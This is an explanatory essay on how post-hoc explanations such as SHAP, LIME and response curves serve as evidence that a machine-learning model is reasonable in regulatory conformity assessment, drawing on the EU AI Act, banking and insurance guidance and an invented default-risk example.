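# Post-hoc explanations as evidence that a model is reasonable in regulatory conformity assessment

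## What has to be shown, and how explanations serve as evidence

A company that wants to use a machine-learning model to grant loans, price insurance or flag patients at risk often has to convince someone outside the development team that the model behaves sensibly. Post-hoc explanations are a common part of the evidence. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's behaviour, produced by a separate method that does not change the model. A typical example is a list of the inputs that raised one applicant's predicted risk. The provider is the company that develops the model or puts it on the market, and it must produce the evidence. The assessor, who may be a regulator, an auditor or an independent validator, judges the evidence.

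The model is a mathematical function too complex for the assessor to read, while ordinary software is easier. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, point out that programmers write the rules of ordinary software, whereas a learning algorithm infers its rules from data, so a specification has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. They also cite a warning from a safety standard for road vehicles that an algorithm can work as it was trained to but not as its developers intended.

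Testing fills part of the gap. A credit model with twenty inputs, each divided into ten bands, has 10<sup>20</sup> possible input combinations, and a test set of a million applicants covers at most one in a hundred trillion of them. Most of these combinations will never occur in a real applicant, but some untested ones will. A lender also observes repayment only on loans it granted, so it has little test data on the kinds of applicants it used to reject. Somebody must still decide whether the outputs are reasonable everywhere the model will be used.

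### Assessment, approval and validation

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the EU's AI Act, defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system fulfils the Act's requirements for such systems. Sometimes a notified body, an organisation designated under EU law to carry out third-party assessments, does this. For high-risk systems that are not embedded in products covered by other EU legislation, the provider generally assesses its own system, according to the Portuguese government's page *Certification and Conformity Assessment*.

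Supervisory approval differs in that a public authority makes the decision. A bank may use its own rating model to calculate the capital it must hold against credit losses only with its supervisor's permission, and it needs permission again before making a material change to the model. The European Banking Authority, which drafts technical standards for EU banks, sets out this arrangement in its *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026). The bank bears the burden of proof. The original text of the EU's capital law for banks, *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), required the bank to validate its rating system and then demonstrate its soundness "to the satisfaction of the competent authority".

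That earlier step, internal validation, is the bank's own examination of whether a model performs as expected and what its limits are. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is not enforceable, recommends that models be challenged by people with enough expertise and independence to be objective and enough standing to get a model changed. It lists interpretability measures as one practical way to judge a model's design when theory is of little help.

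One credit model may go through all three procedures. In its guide to internal models, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) places validation and supervisory approval one after the other in a model's life. The ECB also notes that the AI Act could affect capital models, since banking rules tie those models to the bank's assessments of creditworthiness. Several assessors with different decisions to make may therefore receive the same explanations.

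### Kinds of model and kinds of explanation

Some models are inherently interpretable and need no separate explanation. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on how financial regulators can deal with opaque models, gives decision trees and generalised additive models as examples. An assessor can follow the questions in a decision tree down to the output. A generalised additive model computes its output by adding up separate curves, one for each input, and the assessor can inspect each curve. Post-hoc explanations are for other models, such as deep neural networks, whose many interacting parameters make the computation hard to follow.

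A local explanation concerns one output for one input. It often consists of attributions, which are numbers that assign each input feature a share in the output. SHAP and LIME are well-known methods for producing them. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole population or input range. For example, a response curve plots the output as one input varies. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey, makes the same distinction between explaining a prediction and explaining behaviour as inputs change.

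Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that global explanations matter more to developers, validators and regulators, while local ones matter more to a customer who wants to know why the bank refused a loan. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) sets a higher bar for compliance work, where an explanation should cover the whole model and its users want either the true reason for a decision or an understanding of what the system will do more generally. Local explanations alone give an assessor neither, so the assessor also needs an argument for extending them from the explained cases to the whole model.

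### An example: a default-risk model

A small invented model makes the difficulty easier to see. It predicts the probability that a loan applicant will default from two inputs, yearly income and debt ratio (debts relative to income):

- start with 0.05 + 0.40 × debt ratio;
- add 0.10 if income is below 20,000 euros;
- subtract 0.12 if income is below 20,000 euros and the debt ratio lies from 0.6 up to but not including 0.7.

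One applicant in ten earns below 20,000 euros. The subtraction is a mistake. Few low earners in the training data had a debt ratio in that band, and those few happened to repay, so the learning algorithm fitted a coincidence as if it were a general pattern.

| Debt ratio | Predicted risk, income 20,000 euros or more | Predicted risk, income below 20,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
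| 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

The model rates a low earner as a much safer borrower when their debt ratio rises from 0.55 to 0.60. Inside the band, it even rates low earners as slightly safer than better-paid applicants with the same debt ratio. Anyone can see this in the three-line formula without a post-hoc explanation. But a model made of several hundred decision trees could behave the same way, and the assessor would have only its inputs, its outputs and whatever explanations the provider submitted.

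### Four meanings of "reasonable"

Is this model reasonable? That depends on which of four properties the assessor has in mind.

Accuracy means predicted risks agree with what later happens. Direction means the output moves the way experts expect when an input changes; for example, more debt should not lower the predicted risk. Relevance means the output depends on inputs sensibly connected to the outcome. Lawfulness means the model and its use comply with the law, including rules on discrimination and data protection.

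Banking rules already treat these properties separately. *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, as it stood at the end of 2020, required "good predictive power" and, in a separate sentence, input variables that form "a reasonable and effective basis" for the predictions. Better Regulation's *Human judgement in estimation of risk parameters* (2017) addresses direction in its guidance that banks should assess whether their risk drivers contribute "in line with their economic meaning". To assess lawfulness, a bank has to look beyond the capital rules, and the ECB gives data protection and consumer credit law as examples.

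The example model passes on relevance, since income and debt both bear on default. It fails on direction, but only for low earners with a debt ratio inside the band. It would probably pass on accuracy. Suppose that one in ten low earners is in this group. Among 10,000 applicants that is 100 people, and the model predicts 12 too few defaults among them. Ordinary chance variation in the total number of defaults would hide that shortfall. An accuracy test on this group alone would be more likely to find the error, but someone would first have to think of testing the group.

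A model can just as easily fail in the opposite way. If the bank removed the dip and halved every output, predicted risk would rise with debt at every income, but the bank would expect only half the defaults it will get. Lawfulness is also separate from the other properties. A model may predict well because a postcode stands in for ethnic origin, and a model that gives every applicant the same risk treats everybody alike but is useless for lending.

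Accurate results can also conflict with what experts expect. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Dutch central bank and the Dutch markets authority on a rule requiring the results of credit-risk capital models to be "plausible and intuitive". Machine-learning models sometimes produce unintuitive results that turn out to be better estimates than those of traditional models. An assessor who rejects every model with surprising results will therefore reject some of the more accurate ones. The surprising dip in the example does count against the model, but the assessor can't tell that from the shape of the curve alone and also needs to know how few borrowers lie behind it.

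### The inference behind a submission

Safety engineers have a standard form for arguments of this type, the assurance case. Under the definition in *Ethical Assurance* (2021), it is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a system "will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment". *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes the usual layout, in which a top claim rests on narrower claims and each of those finally rests on evidence. An explanation belongs at the bottom, as evidence. Providers do not always write out the claims in between, but a submission that relies on explanations needs all of these steps:

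1. **Match:** the explanation agrees with what experts expect.
2. **Fidelity:** the explanation is true of the model.
3. **Coverage:** the cases examined represent the range of use.
4. **Conclusion:** therefore the model is reasonable.

The match with expectations is the easiest step to observe and the easiest to manufacture. It carries weight only when it results from a reasonableness check, which compares the model's behaviour, or an explanation of it, with an expectation written down beforehand. An expert who sees the explanation first can find a rationale for almost any pattern, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list misleading explanations that appear plausible among the limits of current techniques. The expectation also has to be specific enough that a model could violate it. "Risk depends on debt and income" fits the example model with or without its dip, whereas the dip violates "Risk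 never falls as the debt ratio rises, at any income".

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Suppose the provider submits this summary of the example model: each extra 0.1 of debt ratio adds 0.04 to the risk, and a low income adds 0.10. Every credit expert would find this reasonable. On the assumption above, the summary matches the model's output for 99 applicants in 100, but not for the remaining one. Such mismatches are hard to check for. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* of 2021 stated that explanations can give an authority confidence, but that concrete methods for producing evidence that an explanation is correct were still lacking. Four years later, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues still found no universally accepted metrics for correctness or completeness.

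One warning sign is instability, which means that an explanation changes considerably when the input, the random seed or the method's settings change slightly. If two competent analysts reach different explanations of the same unchanged model, the assessor cannot tell which one to compare with the expectation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) bases its case on this point: "An audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion." It argues that one specialised kind of explanation, the search for the internal circuits behind a behaviour, does not yet provide evidence that meets this standard. The standard is just as apt for explanations of a credit model.

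The example model would most likely pass the assessment because of a gap in coverage. Suppose an applicant has an income of 18,000 euros, a debt ratio of 0.5 and a predicted risk of 0.35. A local explanation might be that, near this applicant, each extra 0.1 of debt ratio adds 0.04 to the risk, and an income above the threshold would reduce it by 0.10. This is correct for small changes in the debt ratio, and it is what an expert would expect. But an otherwise identical model without the dip would give the same output and explanation for this applicant, so the assessor cannot tell from the explanation which of the two models the provider has built.

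Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this observation into a definition. They consider all the models the assessor thinks possible that give the known prediction, then the subset that also gives the known explanation. Roughly, the explanation is informative if this subset allows fewer patterns of behaviour on other inputs than the full set. They prove that many popular local methods fail this test when the model may be arbitrarily complex, but pass it when the model belongs to a suitably simple class. Explaining more cases will help if the assessor happens to pick a low earner with a debt ratio of 0.65. But if one applicant in a hundred falls inside the dip, a random sample of 50 applicants misses it about 60 percent of the time.

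The conclusion can fail even when the other three steps hold, usually because "reasonable" means something different in the conclusion than it did in the earlier steps. For example, a provider may submit faithful response curves showing that predicted risk rises steadily with debt in every income group. The curves establish the direction of the effect, but the model with halved outputs would produce curves of the same shape. The provider therefore still needs repayment data to show that the predicted risks are the right size, and a legal analysis to show that it may use those inputs at all. The experts' expectation may also be wrong, in which case a model with the same error would pass the check.

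## What regulators ask explanations to show

The rules that cover a model determine how much of this argument its provider has to supply. The binding rules mostly describe who must be able to understand the model, and they leave the choice of explanation method to the provider. The few texts that name SHAP or LIME are guidance or drafts.

### The EU AI Act: what the documentation must contain

Under the AI Act, high-risk AI systems include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, and those in many medical devices. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must write technical documentation that shows the system meets the Act's requirements and gives authorities and notified bodies enough information to check. This rule is in Article 11, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*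 (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The provider must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, and "the relevance of the different parameters". It must also assess which technical measures will help deployers interpret the outputs. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a lender that buys a credit model. Finally, the provider must document its tests, including the metrics, data and signed test reports, and state how accurate the system is for specific groups of people.

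The phrase about parameters is the closest Annex IV comes to requiring a global explanation, but it is ambiguous. In machine learning, parameters are usually the internal numbers a model learns, and a large model has too many for anyone to describe the relevance of each. If the word instead means input features, a global ranking of features would be a natural answer. For the example model, the provider could report that debt ratio and income both matter, and roughly how much, but the same report would be equally true of a model without the dip.

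Articles 13 and 14 concern deployers. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". They must also be able to notice anomalies, override the system, and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it.

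None of these provisions names an explanation method, so a provider could rely on SHAP values, response curves or an inherently interpretable model. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, matches explainability techniques to particular clauses of Article 13, but that is the institute's reading of the law. The purpose of the transparency rules also limits their use to an assessor. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, the legislators wanted to address opacity and help deployers fulfil their own obligations. An explanation that helps a loan officer use one score sensibly may therefore serve Article 13 well but give an assessor little information about the model as a whole.

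The Act is stricter about tests. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds. This comes close to a reasonableness check, because a provider could use such a test to check that predicted risk moves in the expected direction. Suppose the threshold is that raising an applicant's debt ratio by 0.05 may lower the predicted risk for at most one applicant in a thousand. In the example model, the risk falls for every low earner whose debt ratio starts between 0.55 and 0.60. If low earners are as common there as inside the dip, that is about one applicant in 200, and the model fails. But the Act lets the provider decide whether to use this metric. Annex IV also requires a justification of the chosen performance metrics, so an assessor could at least ask why the provider left this one out.

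### Who assesses the system

The Act has two assessment procedures, internal control and assessment by a notified body. AI in regulated products goes through the procedure in the law that covers the product. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out which procedure applies to which systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, rewrote the part on regulated products and changed the dates.

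| Kind of system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

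A consumer credit model therefore needs no outside assessor under the Act. In the internal control procedure, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider assesses compliance by checking its own quality management system, technical documentation, and design and development process. The provider thus decides whether its own explanations are good enough. A national authority can examine the documentation later, but the model can be used without the authority's agreement.

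Article 43 lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure to credit scoring and the other listed uses without a new act of Parliament and Council. The Commission must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the extra work.

Notified bodies can examine much more than the provider's own account. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It may ask the provider for more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must run adequate tests itself. It can obtain the trained model and its parameters only by a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means of verification have proved insufficient.

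That order limits how a notified body can check explanations. It can partly check an attribution's fidelity by running the system on chosen inputs, which would count as testing. It cannot use methods that need the model's internal parameters until it can show that everything else has failed. Until then, it will rely on whatever explanations the provider has put into the documentation.

For AI in medical devices and other regulated products, the amended Article 43 makes the AI Act's requirements part of the assessment under the product's law. Notified bodies that already work under those laws can also assess the AI requirements, provided that authorities have checked their independence and expertise. They have 18 months from the law's entry into force to apply for designation under the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council also added codes that describe what a notified body is competent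 to assess, with separate codes for structured data, text and images. A body with experience of heat maps on medical scans would need a separate code to assess a clinical risk model that uses tabular patient records.

### Delayed dates and missing standards

The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them by 16 months for the listed uses and set the August 2028 date for regulated products. So as of December 2026, no lender has had to produce the Annex IV documentation for a credit model.

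Some systems may not have to meet the requirements for years. A system already in use when the requirements start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A lender that introduces a credit model in November 2027 and doesn't change its design wouldn't have to document it under the Act. Lenders often refit their models to newer data, so their obligations will depend largely on how much refitting counts as a significant change.

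The legislators gave missing standards as one reason for the delay. Harmonised standards are detailed technical standards that European standards bodies, here mainly CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal publishes a reference to such a standard, systems that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. In July 2026 the legislators said that preparation of the AI standards was still delayed and told the Commission to have supporting measures in place in time for the new dates.

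Until a provider can apply a harmonised standard, Annex IV requires it to describe in detail how it has met each requirement and to list any other standards and technical specifications it used. A provider can cite ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 international technical specification on explainability and interpretability in machine learning, to show that its approach follows recognised practice. Because the specification is not a harmonised EU standard, following it creates no presumption of conformity. The provider still has to argue that its explanations are the right evidence for its own model.

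### US banking guidance

US banks have far more freedom. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7, the model risk guidance that banks had followed since 2011, with SR 26-2. The new guidance is not enforceable, so supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

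The guidance separates two questions that people tend to conflate when they call a model "reasonable". One is conceptual soundness, which concerns the model's design, assumptions and data. The agencies accept interpretability measures as evidence on this question, but they do not define these measures or name any.

The agencies discuss reasonableness under outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. Sound practice includes reviewing this analysis "to evaluate the reasonableness and appropriateness of the results". For a credit model, that means checking accuracy first. The agencies also recommend quantitative outcomes analysis where a model's design relies heavily on expert judgment, because it helps show how good that judgment was. This helps guard against errors in the expectation the experts wrote down.

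SR 11-7's description of model testing included evaluating a model's behaviour over a range of input values, and a bank that followed this advice could well have found the dip in the example model. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies no longer mention this check in their passage on testing. They now list tests on data from outside the training sample and from other periods, comparisons of alternative assumptions and methods, and a critical look at data quality. The list is open, so banks can still test across input ranges.

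The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew explicit wording on explainability at the same time. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the OCC's 2021 handbook defined explainability as the extent to which bank staff reasonably understand an AI system's decision processes and outcomes. Examiners were to assess whether a bank's risk ratings for its models took explainability into account. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that introduced the new guidance, withdrew the handbook's model-risk booklet and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

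The new guidance covers conventional machine learning but leaves out generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The agencies said they would soon ask for comments on banks' use of both. For now, SR 26-2 has no counterpart to the passage on interpretability measures for a language model that summarises loan applications, although the agencies still expect a lender's general risk management to cover the tool.

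Models from outside vendors are also difficult because vendors often keep their code, data and methods secret. The 2011 guidance therefore let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis, which means varying the inputs and observing the output, and on comparison with other models. The 2026 guidance also recognises that vendors may withhold information, but it still recommends that banks understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance. A bank without this information may depend heavily on post-hoc explanations because it can produce many of them without seeing inside the model.

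### Insurance and other financial supervisors

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets global standards for insurance supervision, comes closer than the US agencies to making explanation tools a condition of use. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' summary of its 2025 paper on supervising AI, the IAIS says supervisors should require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, above all where these affect customers or solvency. An insurer could deploy a complex system on condition that it also uses tools such as LIME or Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. The IAIS worries that underpricing or unlawful patterns may otherwise go undetected and eventually damage an insurer's finances.

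The condition is weaker than it looks, because the IAIS presents it as one option among several and adds that users should recognise the limitations of such techniques. The IAIS also suggests considering a simpler model where the risk is high or the tools have limitations. Every current tool has limitations, so an insurer that attaches a SHAP report to a complex model also has to argue that the tool's weaknesses do not affect the insurer's conclusion.

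National guidance is mostly vaguer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six guidelines on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States, including two US texts that have since been withdrawn. Only a couple mentioned explainability explicitly, while in the others it was implicit in provisions on documentation, validation or the board's understanding of models. The review also found that when scrutiny depends on risk, the models that are hardest to explain tend to face the strongest demands for explanation, because being hard to explain tends to raise a model's risk rating and a higher rating brings more demanding validation.

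Canada is the clearest exception. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) wrote in the 2023 draft of its Guideline E-23 that validation should ensure relevant stakeholders can understand a model. OSFI's wording covers different stakeholders, and an explanation that satisfies a board member may be useless to a validator. OSFI published the final guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027.

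The Swiss financial supervisor, FINMA, says it examines explainability in depth where firms have to justify decisions to investors, clients, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, its assessment includes understanding what drives an application's results, or how the application behaves under different conditions, so that FINMA can judge whether the results are plausible and robust. This is more relevant to the default-risk model than a general call for transparency, because an assessor who asked how predicted risk changes for low earners as debt rises would find the dip.

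EU banking supervisors apply binding capital rules that do not mention SHAP or any other explanation method. In its guide to internal models, the ECB expects banks to keep machine-learning models adequately explainable and to justify extra complexity with better performance. The EBA's 2023 report on machine learning in capital models likewise describes a trade-off between explainability and performance. The issue is practical because the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate regulatory capital for credit risk.

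In the United States, insurance is regulated by the states. Their regulators' joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), adopted a white paper in 2020 on reviewing the predictive models behind insurers' rates. It advises reviewers to look for a rational explanation of an input, meaning a plausible account, understandable to an educated layperson, of how the input relates to real circumstances or behaviour that affect losses. The account does not have to prove causation. This checks the input's relevance, so it can catch an arbitrary or obscure input, but it is weaker at catching a sensible input that the model uses badly. Debt ratio has a good rational explanation, yet the example model lowers the predicted risk of some applicants as their debt rises.

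### Medicines manufacturing: a draft that names the methods

The most specific text comes from outside finance. PIC/S's *Annex 22* is a draft annex to the guidelines on good manufacturing practice for medicines. PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, consulted on it jointly with the European Commission. The draft covers AI models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as one that decides whether to accept or reject a product.

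When a manufacturer tests such a model, the system should record which features of the test data contributed to each classification or decision. The draft recommends using SHAP, LIME or heat maps (which mark the parts of an image that influenced the output) where applicable. Before anyone approves the test results, someone must review the recorded features "to ensure that a model is making decisions based on relevant and appropriate features". For example, a model that rejects vials because of the lighting in the photographs could pass an accuracy test but fail this review.

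The draft requires an expert in the manufacturing process to take responsibility for describing the full range of inputs, including rare variations, and it requires the test data to include all the relevant subgroups. The attributions therefore come from a deliberately broad set of cases. A provider who followed the same rule for the default-risk model would need low earners with high debt in its test data, and would be less likely to miss the dip than a provider who explained 50 randomly chosen applicants.

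The draft covers the other steps in less detail. It requires the manufacturer to fix acceptance criteria for performance before testing starts, but it has no such rule for features, so a reviewer could see the recorded features first and then decide that they are appropriate. The draft also doesn't call for the manufacturer to check that SHAP or LIME has identified the features the model used. Finally, a list of relevant features doesn't show whether each one raised or lowered the output. For a low earner inside the dip, income and debt ratio would still be the two features behind the output, and a reviewer who looked only at which features contributed would approve them.

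A case from a manufacturer shows why coverage matters. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a November 2026 column by the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes an AI tool that classified production incidents by risk. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable on its own. A later review by site showed that the tool always rated incidents from one packaging plant as low or medium risk. Some should have been rated high. The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site, and it gave low scores when words such as "sterile" were absent. Nobody could see this from a single case, because the fault lay in how the tool treated a whole site.

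The EMA (2026), the EU's medicines agency, reported about 1,300 comments from the consultation on the draft and expected a final text by the end of 2026. In early November it was still a draft, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The draft's scope is among the contested points. It states that models which keep learning during use, or which can give different outputs for identical inputs, should not be used in critical applications, which rules out language models. After the consultation showed support for allowing them, the agency held a workshop in mid-2026 on what safeguards would be needed (EMA, *Good manufacturing practice*). If the final text admits such models, SHAP values and heat maps may no longer suit every model it covers.

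### What firms use

Firms have settled on a few methods without much direction from regulators. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that feature importance and SHAP were the most widely used methods in a 2024 survey of UK financial institutions by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Feature importance ranks inputs by how much the model relies on them overall. The EBA's 2023 report also lists counterfactual explanations among the methods that surveyed banks use. These identify a small change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome.

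Popular explanation methods do not always show the direction of a feature's effect. Feature importance gives no direction, so it cannot show whether more debt raises or lowers the predicted risk. SHAP values have signs, but analysts lose them when they average the absolute values over many applicants to get a global ranking. A bank that submits only these rankings gives evidence of which features matter to the model, but almost none of the direction of their effects.

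The same UK survey found that about half of the firms only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because they had bought models from third parties. Explanation tools may improve that understanding, but a firm that knows little about a model's training data or intended use will also find it hard to notice when an explanation is wrong.

### Explanations for the people affected

A person turned down by a lender is owed a different kind of explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that EU data protection law entitled her to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula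 or algorithm would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The authority or court may see more than the customer does, but only to decide how much the customer should learn, not to certify the model.

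The AI Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a chapter on disclosure under EU law, treats such rights separately from the information providers must give deployers and from the limited information the public gets through a register of high-risk systems. In the United States, the law requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific main reasons for the refusal, but the guidance for banks on using interpretability measures to validate the whole model is voluntary.

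The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) also recommends more comprehensive technical information for auditors and supervisors than for policyholders. In one of its examples, a customer is told that driving history had a 40 percent impact on the premium, vehicle type 30 percent and location 20 percent. A customer may find that helpful, but an assessor could not tell from it whether a worse driving record raises the premium, or whether it does so for all drivers.

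An explanation can also be true and useful to the applicant but omit what the assessor needs. Suppose the lender in the example approves loans only when the predicted risk is 0.30 or less, and refuses an applicant with an income of 18,000 euros, a debt ratio of 0.55 and a predicted risk of 0.37. The lender can truthfully explain that with an income of 20,000 euros, the applicant's risk would have been 0.27 and the loan would have been approved. The loan would also have been approved if the applicant's debt ratio had been 0.60. No sensible lender would advise a customer to take on more debt, so the customer is unlikely to be told this, and an assessor who sees only the letters sent to customers will not learn it either.

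## Checking outputs across the range of inputs

An assessor can find out how a model treats applicants in general by changing the inputs and seeing what happens to the output. This requires only running the model, so it works even when a vendor keeps the model's workings secret.

### The procedure

For the default-risk model, a check of the debt ratio could go as follows:

1. Fix the range of intended use, for example incomes from 10,000 to 200,000 euros and debt ratios from 0 to 1.
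2. Write down the expected direction and size of the effect before anyone sees a curve. For example: "At any income, predicted risk never falls as the debt ratio rises, and each extra 0.1 of debt ratio adds between 0.02 and 0.06."
3. Choose a grid of debt ratios, and a set of applicants whose other inputs will stay as they are.
4. Run the model for every applicant at every grid value, and plot the results as response curves.
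5. Compare the curves with the written expectation.
6. Record the verdict, together with the model version, the grid, the applicants and every violation, so that another analyst can repeat the check.

Writing down how the output should change with each input takes the most expertise, because for some inputs it should not always move in the same direction. Alif and Afrin (2026), in *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation*, tested neural networks on credit, census, medical and criminal-justice data. They set no rule for age in one model that predicts income, because income does not consistently rise or fall with age.

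Other expectations involve several inputs at once. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) checked models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways towards a river bank or other open edge. One rule was that the predicted hazard must not fall as the shaking gets stronger. Another was that a model must not predict sliding more than 2.5 kilometres from an open edge when the shaking is weak. The second rule depends on both distance and shaking, so a curve for distance alone could not test it.

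### Individual curves and averages

To draw a response curve, the analyst has to decide what to do with the other inputs. The simplest choice is to keep them at one real applicant's values. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, called the result an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. Let f be the model, v the value given to the input under study, and r<sub>i</sub> the rest of applicant i's inputs. Then:

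ICE<sub>i</sub>(v) = f(v, r<sub>i</sub>)

An ICE curve involves no averaging, so a data set of 10,000 applicants gives 10,000 curves. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, had already proposed a single summary curve, partial dependence, which is the average of the ICE curves of all n applicants:

PD(v) = (1/n) × [f(v, r<sub>1</sub>) + f(v, r<sub>2</sub>) + … + f(v, r<sub>n</sub>)]

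A partial dependence curve, which is an average, describes an input's effect completely if that effect adds to, or multiplies, the effect of the other inputs. Otherwise, it can hide effects that differ between cases. Goldstein and colleagues simulated data in which one input raised the outcome steeply in half the cases and lowered it just as steeply in the other half. The fitted model's partial dependence curve was almost flat, as if the input had no effect.

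Partial dependence also has a problem with correlated inputs, because it combines each value v with every applicant's other inputs. Suppose a credit model uses age and length of credit history. To compute the average at a history of 30 years, the analyst has to assign that history to every applicant, including the 22-year-olds. The average then includes predicted risks for impossible applicants, although the model had no training data on such cases.

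*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) shows that partial dependence curves can be wrong when inputs are strongly correlated. In one test, two inputs were nearly equal in all 200 training cases, and the outcome was the first input plus the square of the second. A decision tree fitted to these data greatly overestimated the outcome where the first input was low and the second high, a combination that never occurred in training. The partial dependence curve for the first input averages over such combinations, so it was much too high at low values.

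An obvious remedy is to average only over applicants whose real value is close to v. But if heavily indebted applicants also tend to earn less, a curve for debt drawn this way will include part of the effect of income. Apley instead proposed accumulated local effects (ALE), in a paper whose 2020 version has Zhu as co-author. The analyst divides the input's range into intervals with edges z<sub>0</sub>, z<sub>1</sub>, z<sub>2</sub> and so on, sets ALE(z<sub>0</sub>) to zero, and works upwards:

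ALE(z<sub>k</sub>) = ALE(z<sub>k−1</sub>) + mean of [f(z<sub>k</sub>, r<sub>i</sub>) − f(z<sub>k−1</sub>, r<sub>i</sub>)]

The mean covers only applicants whose real value lies between z<sub>k−1</sub> and z<sub>k</sub>. For a 22-year-old with a two-year credit history, the analyst might therefore compare predictions at one year and three, but never at 30. Each applicant's other inputs stay the same, so their effects largely cancel out. Finally, the analyst shifts the curve so that its average over the data is zero. An ALE curve can therefore show whether predicted risk rises with debt, but not whether the overall level of predicted risk is right.

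In Apley's test, the ALE curves came close to the true effects. ALE also needs only two model runs per applicant, while partial dependence needs one for every grid value, or 25 times as many with 50 grid values. But ALE is still an average, so it can hide a fault that affects few people.

### The curves of the default-risk model

For example, one in ten of the default-risk model's applicants earns below 20,000 euros, so the partial dependence at a debt ratio of 0.6 is 0.9 × 0.29 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.288.

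| Debt ratio | Partial dependence | ICE curve, income 40,000 euros | ICE curve, income 18,000 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.260 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.288 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.340 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

The average curve passes the check because it rises by 0.028 and then by 0.052, both within the expected 0.02 to 0.06. The low earner's curve fails because predicted risk falls by 0.08 and then rises by 0.16. If a provider submitted only the average curve, the curve would be accurate, but an assessor could not detect the low earner's dip from it.

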